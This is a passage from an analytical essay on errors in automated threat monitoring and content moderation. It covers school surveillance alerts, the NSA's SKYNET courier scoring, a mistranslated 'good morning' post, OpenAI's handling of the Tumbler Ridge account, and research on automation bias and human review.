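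A single model is likely to misclassify similar jokes in the same way wherever they appear, much as the matching bank repeated one mistake with the Colombian cartoon. Reviewers make different mistakes from one another, so one may leave up a joke that another would wrongly remove. Unlike a matching bank, a model can take the caption into account. Meta can also correct the model centrally once somebody notices the pattern, but nobody noticed it with the cartoon despite about 210 successful appeals.

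Meta says that people will continue to make the most critical decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. This is sensible, given how much harm a mistake would do. But these decisions come at the end of the process, so reviewers will see only the cases that models flag or users bring to them. A threat that a model classifies as a joke will normally not reach them.

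## What alert counts and case reports show about threat monitoring

A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, but mistakes can be harder to undo when a school, a chatbot company or an intelligence agency looks for threats. A false alarm can put someone in a police cell before anybody has read the rest of the conversation, and a missed threat can end in deaths. These organisations publish even less about their errors than Meta does. The public evidence consists of a few counts of alerts and detailed accounts of single cases that went badly wrong.

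### Alerts from school accounts

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The vendors keep their rates of false alerts private, but the Associated Press obtained data on one district, Lawrence in Kansas, through a public records request. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

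That leaves a little over 400 alerts that officials thought worth attention, a precision of just over a third. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.9% in the invented base-rate example, which covers only real threats. Far more students are unhappy or in trouble than are planning an attack, so the base rate of things a school should look into is much higher. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if all of those fell within the ten months, they would be only a few per cent of the alerts.

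The false alarms had different causes. With homework, the software lacked information about why the text was written. One student, Natasha Torkzaban, said it flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health", which suggests that the software gave the phrase more weight than the rest of the document. In a photography class, Gaggle seems simply to have mistaken pictures for nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office.

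In the photography case, an automatic process had deleted the pictures from the students' Google Drives before anybody looked into the alert. Some students used copies on their own devices to show that the alarm was false. Without those copies, the school would have had no pictures to check the accusation against. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

Officers in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, told public board meetings that the school safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts. The Act is a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation for people who pose a risk to themselves or others.

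The figures don't show what the evaluations found in the 72 cases, so we can't tell how many of the children needed to be hospitalised. Some may be alive because of an alert, but others may have been hospitalised unnecessarily. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

The alert counts from Lawrence and Polk County can't be compared. Lawrence received about 120 alerts a month and Polk County about ten, but the Polk figure covers only alerts that reached the safety programme, which may have been the most serious ones. A district's monitoring can look precise or reckless depending on the stage at which it counts alerts.

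### A joke that ended in a cell

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. Her friends had teased her about her tanned complexion and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one asked about her plans for that Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell.

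Her mother calls the message wrong and stupid but says the context showed it wasn't a threat. Lurye doesn't establish whether anyone at the school read the rest of the exchange before the arrest, so it isn't clear whether the school lacked the context of the teasing or had it and didn't use it. Missing context also can't fully explain what followed, because the family had had time to explain the joke before a court confined the student to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

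Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school system hadn't used the product as intended. He said it is meant to catch early warning signs so that adults can step in before a problem reaches the police, and he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". The same alert could have led to an awkward talk with a teacher instead. But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. The girl's message didn't mention a school, but a cautious administrator working under that law has little reason to wait for more context.

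Fiction causes the same kind of error, usually with milder results. The Associated Press also reported in 2025 that a school in Vancouver, Washington, called in a student over a short story.

Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, makes a similar defence to Patterson's, saying that the software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". Anne Costello, a member of the Lawrence school board, defended the false alarms themselves, telling a meeting in 2024, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." This is the cost rule from the first section. If a missed suicide is hundreds of times worse than a pointless trip to the principal's office, a school should accept many pointless trips.

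Costello's trade-off involves both false alarms and missed threats, but officials can count only the false alarms. Nobody reads the messages that the software leaves unflagged, and the system doesn't cover plans a student makes on a private phone. A later suicide or attack might expose a miss, but only if somebody went back through the account, and a single district could go years without such an event even if its software were useless. Successes are nearly as hard to count. If a counsellor talks to a worried student and nothing happens, the alert may have saved a life or may have been wrong. A school board therefore cannot use a count of "dozens of imminent threats" to work out the software's recall, the share of real threats it catches.

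### How the NSA scored a journalist as a courier

Intelligence agencies faced the same arithmetic on a much larger scale more than a decade ago. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) is a set of secret slides about finding al-Qaeda's couriers from mobile phone records. The Intercept (2015) published the slides, which Edward Snowden had leaked. The programme used metadata, which shows where phones went and when they made or received calls, but not what anyone said.

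The analysts knew of only seven couriers' phones and wanted to find others used in similar ways among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan, using 80 measures of calling and travel. To test a method, they left out one courier, trained the program on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the missing courier against phones picked at random, which they assumed belonged to people of no interest. They repeated this for each courier.

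The best methods used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. The slides give each method's false-alarm rate at the point where it missed half the couriers. The last column below applies that rate to all 55 million phones.

| Method | False-alarm rate when missing half the couriers | The same rate across 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier, all measures | 20% | 11 million |
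| Random forest trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest trained also on phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The NSA described its random forest's false-alarm rates as very low, "if we're allowed to miss half of them". The rates are low as percentages, but most flags would still be wrong if Pakistan had a hypothetical 100 couriers' phones. The best version would find 50 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 other phones, for a precision of about 1%. Half its flags would be right only if there were 8,800 couriers' phones. The rates are also unreliable, because with only seven couriers, each one changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points.

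The NSA analysts ranked the phones and looked at the top scorers; they didn't propose to treat everyone above that line as a courier. Of the 500 highest scorers, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas random choice would have produced fewer than one, so the scores clearly picked up something. But people under surveillance aren't necessarily couriers, and The Intercept notes that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service. The extra training phones also came from reports that analysts had filtered for "interesting" travel patterns, so the program may partly have learned to find the sort of person who already interested analysts.

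According to one slide, the highest scorer among those who travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also lists him as working for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages, work that would require much of the travel and contact that the program associated with couriers.

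The program was not supplied with information about anyone's job, so no improvement to the random forest would have let it distinguish a courier from a reporter who visits the same people. The analysts did know the man was a reporter, since his job is on the slide, but they presented him as an example of the program working.

Zaidan was probably under suspicion before SKYNET flagged him. He already had a number on a terrorist watch list, which, as The Intercept points out, suggests an earlier intelligence file. This makes the episode more troubling in one respect. Analysts who test a program by checking whether it finds people they already suspect can count an old mistake about someone as evidence that the program is accurate. The high score can then seem to confirm the mistake.

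The US government has never explained the label, and the NSA declined to answer questions, so the public record can't prove that Zaidan was a false alarm, though the available evidence favours him. Peter Bergen, who has written several books on al-Qaeda and had known Zaidan for well over a decade, called him a first-class journalist. In letters found in his compound after his death in 2011, bin Laden discusses how to answer Zaidan's questions for a documentary and worries that the Americans might be tracking Zaidan. The slides don't show that anyone acted against Zaidan because of his score.

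### An arrest over "good morning"

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself smiling, with a coffee and a cigarette, beside a bulldozer. He captioned it "good morning" in Arabic. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes a Haaretz report that Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

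Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's automatic translation got his "good morning" post wrong. A single letter separates the colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" from "hurt them". Officers discovered the error only while interrogating him, and then released him (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). They had questioned him for several hours, and Facebook apologised (Privacy International, *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest*).

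The most damning detail, that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, comes from Haaretz. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reported that the police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's fuller account.

The translation system misread the caption, much as Discord's system mistook chessboards for illegal images. The police then used context, which made things worse. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the picture seemed to confirm the false translation. But it also showed a builder having coffee at a building site, which fits "good morning" well. After reading a frightening translation, the officers evidently gave more weight to the frightening interpretation of the bulldozer. Extra context helps only if somebody uses it to test the machine's reading as well as to support it. Here the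 most useful context was the original caption, and the officers needed someone who could read it.

### What OpenAI and the police each knew about Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. The user had described gun violence over several days. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, some employees thought the messages could signal real violence and wanted to alert the police. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI only banned the account.

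O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February that the company's reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which it gave to the police.

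OpenAI had the conversations, and the police separately knew about earlier mental-health visits and firearms. Because OpenAI made no referral, nobody combined this information before the attack.

### A threshold that needed facts from outside the chat

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence with ChatGPT. This implies that reviewers previously relied on finding those details in the chat.

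Those criteria could easily fail in this case. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) describes a court filing in which OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If so, a reviewer could have read every message without finding the target. The police had the information about firearms. In June 2025 the attack was still eight months away, so there may have been no date to find. OpenAI uses the school's absence from the messages to defend itself. That is a reasonable defence of the reviewers but a much weaker one of the criteria, because it suggests that someone can carry out a school shooting without ever giving the chatbot the detail that reviewers were waiting for.

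Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company calls the police only when it estimates at least a 10% chance that a user will attack someone. Its reviewers find 1,000 accounts with equally alarming chats, and two of the users will go on to attack someone. From the chats alone, each user has a 0.2% chance of being an attacker. The police have records of both firearms and a past crisis for 20 of the 1,000, including the two attackers. With those records, the chance is 10% for those 20 users and zero for the other 980. The company never calls because it doesn't have the police records that would raise its estimate to 10%.

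A referral is therefore partly a way of asking for missing context. But finding the 20 means giving the police 1,000 names, and 998 of those people will never attack anyone.

Mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. That claim is hard to test because everybody at OpenAI now knows the outcome. OpenAI could test the criteria more fairly by giving reviewers a mix of old cases with the outcomes hidden and seeing which ones they refer.

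O'Leary says in her letter that work on the criteria began "several months" before she wrote it, so at least some of that work seems to predate the attack. She doesn't mention anyone going back over accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the older criteria, and the new threshold wouldn't affect those cases unless someone reopened them.

### The lawsuits

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in April that the country's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed regret in a published letter that the company hadn't alerted the police.

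Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families sued OpenAI, and in September the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss their cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days later, British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit in California. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, supplying a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

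One of the province's complaints is about missing context. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province objects to OpenAI's model guidelines because, it says, they advised ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" without asking users to clarify what they meant. Unlike a filter scanning posts, a chatbot can ask, although the user may lie. OpenAI says its production models don't fully follow the guidelines.

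In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss 41 suits. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that the company had no duty to warn the police, and that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist with a duty to protect third parties. They also said use of the account had fallen from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. A drop in messages is poor evidence that the danger had passed, though it could suggest the conversations had become less important to the user.

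On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret. She ordered the parties to file largely unredacted versions of the complaints by 8 December, omitting passages that could help someone make weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) also reports the decision. The ruling concerns public access to the records and does not settle the question of negligence.

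The main claims about the case have quite different support:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account without a referral | OpenAI's own letter; the plaintiffs rely on the same sequence |
| Staff wanted to alert the police and leaders refused | Unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, summarised by Mint; also alleged in the lawsuits |
| None of the messages mentioned the school | OpenAI's court filing |
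| One phone call could have prevented the attack | British Columbia's complaint |

The released conversations may settle the claim about the school. They could also show how alarming the messages looked in June 2025, although readers today will find it hard to set aside what happened afterward.

### Why one case can't settle the policy

British Columbia's claim about the phone call is the hardest to prove, because no one can know how the eight months would have gone if the call had been made. A call would have given the police the conversations, which might have prompted a visit, a search for weapons or treatment. But the police already knew about the mental-health visits and the firearms, and the attack still happened.

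The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Tumbler Ridge is famous because the user killed people. If a hundred others wrote similar messages that month and did nothing, newspapers would not have reported them, and without those cases we can't tell whether OpenAI's reviewers missed an obvious danger or one that looked just like the harmless cases. The Palestinian worker's case became news because the error was so absurd. Counting famous misses and false alarms therefore can't show which error is more common, or how often missing context causes either.

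A single case can still disprove a general rule. If OpenAI is right about the messages, Tumbler Ridge disproves the idea that a dangerous user will eventually name the target. An organisation can also use the case to check whether the same account would get through its procedure again. To judge the drawbacks of a looser rule, it would need to look at everyone else the rule would catch.

### Earlier referral and the people it would catch

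According to Mint, OpenAI employees from several departments met in the summer of 2025, before the attack, and went through about ten cases to decide what should trigger a referral to police. The company was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Investigators wanted to refer many more, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company warned that police turning up unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

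In one case, a teenager in Texas spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT. He uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI didn't contact the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. The company did contact the police about a student in Tennessee whose chats looked like preparation for a school attack.

The Texas case looked worse than Tumbler Ridge in target and means, because the teenager's chats involved a school and a gun. Yet as far as anyone knows he was fantasising, while the Tumbler Ridge user, who apparently never mentioned a school, later attacked one. Details in a chat may be a poor guide to who will act, though two cases are far too few to establish that. The outcome in Texas doesn't show that the decision was right, because a reviewer looking at a gun and a map couldn't have known that nothing would happen.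 "No violence that employees are aware of" is also weak reassurance.

The argument for earlier referral is strongest when the first step is small, such as an officer checking whether the household has firearms and a history of crises. Most role-players would never know about the check. A ban without a referral stops the company from monitoring the user and doesn't get help to anyone. British Columbia adds that OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

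OpenAI can't control what the police do after it gives them a user's name. The Tennessee girl spent a night in a cell over one sentence. Someone who has worked for a month on a novel about a school shooting would give reviewers hundreds of worrying pages, possibly with a more detailed plan than any real attacker would type. The homework alerts in Lawrence suggest that such writing is common. Looser criteria will flag more of these writers, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a rare kind of fiction could lead to many referrals.

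Referrals seem to have risen steeply already. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's own count. At that pace there would be more than 800 a year, at least 27 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30, if the two counts cover the same kinds of case. The increase could mean that OpenAI is catching dangerous people it used to miss, or that it is sending police to the homes of more harmless people, such as novelists and bored teenagers. Both are probably happening, but OpenAI gave no baseline, so the proportions are unknown. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. To be useful, they would have to say how many conversations staff reviewed and what police follow-up found, including how often the suspect was writing a story.

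## What studies of human reviewers show

People at OpenAI read the Tumbler Ridge user's chats before the company decided against a referral, so human review didn't prevent that miss. Organisations still offer human review as the main safeguard against a machine's mistakes, but it can't catch misses when reviewers see only what the machine has flagged. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025. An injured student alleges that Omnilert's gun-detection software was running but failed to identify the attacker's handgun before he opened fire. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, Omnilert's human monitors had no alert from the software to review.

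### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Researchers divide automation bias errors into commission, acting on a machine's wrong advice, and omission, failing to act because the machine raised no alert. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems killed three people. The equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles had failed, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

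People also sometimes reject a correct answer from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer and substituted their own. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

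Past experience with a system can make a reviewer trust it too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen a machine be right 500 times has little reason to look hard at the next case. People who work with a machine that is nearly always wrong learn to dismiss its alerts, including the correct ones, as Axelsson expected of his security officer. This is often called the cry-wolf effect. It differs from a general dislike of algorithms because ignoring a system that is usually wrong is a reasonable habit, though it fails when the system is right.

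### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, responded to advice. The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft whose features were partly or entirely obscured, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it or keep their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

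Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That may understate the advice's influence, since people have little reason to switch when the adviser agrees with them. If the advice contradicted people's first answers in half of those rounds, and they switched only then, they switched in about 46% of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

Information about the adviser's training had surprisingly little effect on participants. Hearing about extensive testing raised switching by 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and 1.6 when it was a human. Difficulty had a larger effect, raising switching in the harder rounds by 3.5 points for AI advice and 4.1 for human advice.

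The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch to an AI's advice. Background was measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They interpret this to mean that complete novices are wary of AI, beginners trust it too much, and experienced people rely on it about as much as they should.

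The hump is real, but the switching rate can't establish that last part, because it combines switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. A group that switches 16% of the time might be discerning or merely stubborn, and telling which would require separate rates for good and bad advice. Switching to a wrong answer isn't always a sign of bias, either. In the practice rounds, which had clear pictures and no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five, hardly better than chance. People who do that poorly should probably listen to a well-tested adviser. There is also little data at the expert end of the scale, since only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

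In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy, and the public sample came from nine countries. The result is still mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a reviewer's tendency to defer isn't fixed.

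In both experiments, participants had only a picture and a recommendation, and couldn't ask air traffic control for a flight plan. The results therefore show how people weigh a machine's opinion against their own when they can't check either. Moderators are often in this position, but an organisation could give its reviewers a way to check.

### Whether a person and a machine beat the better of the two

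Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever partner did better alone, using Hedges' g, which is roughly

$$g=\frac{\text{average of the combination}-\text{average of the better partner}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with a small correction for sample size. The pooled result was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so on average the combination did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The effect is modest. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, a randomly chosen result from the combination beats one from the better partner about 44% of the time, instead of 50%.

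Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved on the people's performance when the people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. They also found losses in tasks that involve making a decision, as moderation and threat assessment do, and significantly better results in tasks that involve creating something.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this with an automated pipeline that finds new experiments and adds those that qualify. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, the result was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This agrees with the earlier finding, but it doesn't show that combinations have got worse, because the two intervals overlap substantially and the sets of studies differ. Both analyses also mix many kinds of task, so neither figure is an estimate for content moderation.

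A little arithmetic shows how adding a careful person can lower accuracy. Let e be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, a the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer overturns, and b the share of right answers that the reviewer overturns by mistake. Review raises accuracy only if

$$e\times a>(1-e)\times b$$

A hypothetical reviewer who overturns half of a machine's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones would raise accuracy from 60% to 74%. If the machine were right 90% of the time, the same reviewer would lower accuracy to 86%, because the machine would give nine right answers for every wrong one. Real reviewers may catch fewer mistakes, as the physicians checking draft messages did. A reviewer who caught a third of the errors made by a 90%-accurate machine would lower its accuracy by overturning only 4% of its right answers.

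These findings don't justify removing human reviewers. A person working with AI can do worse than the better of the two alone and still do better than a person working without AI. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but preventing one needless armed response may be worth several extra milder errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved performance in experiments where the person alone did better than the AI. Context matters here because a reviewer who can read a conversation that the AI can't is likely to be the better judge of it.

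### Reviewers who see only what the machine saw

Many human reviewers lack context. In 2024 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, attributed a number of wrongful removals to human reviewers who had decided without seeing the conversation around a post. This is the company's own explanation, and it doesn't include how many mistakes had this cause. It is still believable, because replacing a machine with a person doesn't supply the missing conversation. Review without context can even make an error harder to correct, since the decision then appears to rest on two independent judgements.

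Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators for an article in September 2025, and 12 said that AI tools had made their work harder. Thirteen people are too few to represent the industry, and moderators have a reason to dislike software that may replace them. Any figures they give for how often the tools go wrong are impressions, because nobody shows them a random sample of the tools' decisions. Tools that work well could also make the job harder, because if they handle the easy cases, moderators spend whole shifts on ambiguous ones, which is exhausting. Those are also the cases where a reviewer most needs time and the surrounding conversation.

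### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

The best-documented failure of human review in threat monitoring is the Baltimore case from the first section. People reviewed the alert repeatedly, and one group judged it correctly.

Taki Allen, who was 16, had football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. That evening he and three friends stood outside the school until their lift home came, and he had been eating a packet of crisps. Omnilert's software, which examines footage from thousands of cameras in the county's schools, flagged him as possibly holding a gun. It put the probability at 90%, according to the lawsuit the four students later filed.

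A person at Omnilert then looked at the image and agreed with the software. In The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, the company's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it. The spokesperson added that it still looked like a gun to most people, even those who knew it wasn't one. Allen, who had been shown the image by the police, said it looked like a bag of chips. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and concluded that the main trigger was the movement, position and angle of his hand.

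Omnilert forwarded the image at 7.04 pm, with a short video and the camera's location. Two school safety officials and a county police representative reviewed the alert, saw that there was no threat and cancelled it by 7.06. Under the school system's rules, the cancellation should have ended the response.

At 7.17 the school's principal, Catherine Smith, contacted the school's police officer about the original alert, and he called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, according to the Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) timeline. At least six police cars came. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, citing the lawsuit, reports that many of the officers had drawn their guns, and that they made all four students kneel and put them in handcuffs before searching them. They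 found no gun. The lawsuit also quotes an officer thanking the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

Omnilert's reviewer made the same mistake as the software. Automation bias may have contributed, since the image arrived as a suspected gun, but the reviewer's job was also difficult. The software at Kenwood sends people only the images that most resemble guns, so they can mistake even its false alarms for guns, whereas nobody would have been fooled by Discord's chessboards. A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, also went into lockdown after detection software flagged a clarinet. ZeroEyes, which supplied the software, has human analysts confirm each detection before alerting anyone, and they evidently confirmed this one (Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*).

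The officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert did better. Having the video as well as the still image may have helped them, but it isn't clear from the public accounts what changed their minds.

### What the 99% figure means

The students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. Their lawsuit, citing the inspector general, alleges that more than 99% of the system's alerts in county schools were false. Matthews points out that the inspector general's findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. Some of the others showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look, and an alert that correctly picks out a replica gun is hard to call false.

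However, the 1% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to send armed officers. If both rates held throughout, about 400 of every 10,000 objects the software flagged reached the schools, and fewer than four needed the police.

These conditions are ideal for the cry-wolf effect. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Spread evenly over its 165 schools, that is about one alert per school every two weeks. An alert that needed the police would then reach a particular principal less than once in three and a half years. A safety official who cancelled every alert without opening it would be right more than 99% of the time, but would also cancel any that showed a real gun. The correct cancellation at Kenwood is therefore weak evidence of how well the officials would recognise a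 real threat. The inspector general's counts don't show this either, because they record what staff did with the alerts, not how they would respond to a convincing picture of a gun.

Nobody at Kenwood ignored a real alarm, however. Somebody acted on a false one that other people had already dismissed.

### A cancellation that stopped nothing

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Banner's account of the inspector general's report. Only the safety staff were supposed to decide how to respond. Baltimore County Public Schools says other administrators get alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes," but it is hard for a principal to see a picture of what looks like an armed student at her own school and not act on it.

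The cancellation came as a separate text message. The principal had opened the alert on her phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general found that zooming in could lead someone to overlook the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who by then had cleared the grounds.

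The school system's spokesperson gave inconsistent accounts of the protocol. She first said that the principal had followed it by alerting the school's police officer, but later said that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. County officials told the investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but they couldn't produce attendance logs, and nobody had received individual training. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, states that the inspector general found the principal had no Omnilert training, and that she wrote in her message that the object "might not" be a weapon. If this second-hand account is accurate, her doubt was lost by the time officers set off to find a suspicious person with a weapon.

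The students' lawyers give a harsher account. They say the principal overrode the cancellation, and Engel asks whether she had the authority to do so. They also say the responding officers had the picture of Allen and didn't look at it before drawing their guns. "Overrode" implies that the principal knew about the cancellation, which she denies, and the court hasn't decided between the two accounts. The outcome for the students was the same either way, because the procedure allowed a cancelled alert to reach the police as an active threat. Omnilert replied to the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled," but nothing enforced that on 20 October.

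The case contains two failures. First, the software misidentified an object. Then, eleven minutes after the alert was cancelled, the principal acted without taking account of the cancellation, which changed what the picture meant. The notice had reached her phone but she hadn't taken it in, so this time a person left an available fact unused. A more accurate gun detector would have made this incident less likely, but it would not have stopped someone from passing on another cancelled alert.

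The inspector general also found that the software showed no bias, because it doesn't consider race or gender. That reason concerns the software's inputs. It doesn't establish that the software errs equally often for everyone, and it doesn't address the people who acted afterwards. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, questioned whether the principal would have contacted the police if Allen and his friends, who are Black, had been white, which an audit of the detector can't determine.

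### Human review as a defence of the system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight can do harm by making a poor system look acceptable. In his view, people mostly can't do what oversight policies expect of them, but the promise of a human check still reassures the public, helps agencies justify tools they might otherwise have to abandon, and lets blame fall on the reviewer.

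The county's first response to the Kenwood incident fits this rather well. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, says the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert so that people could look. Omnilert likewise said its system had operated as designed. By this standard, a false alarm isn't a failure of the software, because reviewers are supposed to identify false alarms. Rogers also described a process in which a person must verify a threat before police respond, but police had just searched four students at gunpoint over a threat that the people responsible had examined and rejected.

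Defenders of human review can cite the same evening. The safety officials had the video, knew what they were looking for and corrected the machine's mistake within about two minutes. If their decision had controlled what happened next, Allen would have gone home without learning of the alert. Experimental evidence points the same way, since people add most where they are better judges than the machine, which is more likely when they know something it doesn't. Baltimore's safety officials had the context they needed, unlike Instagram's reviewers, but couldn't ensure that others acted on their decision.

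This is a good reply to the claim that review can't work, but it doesn't answer much of Green's objection. An organisation that relies on human review to justify its system is making a factual claim about its reviewers, and should be able to show how many errors they catch, how many correct alerts they dismiss, and whether anyone follows their decisions. After two years and thousands of alerts, Baltimore County couldn't show who had attended the training.

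## How to build human review into an automated system

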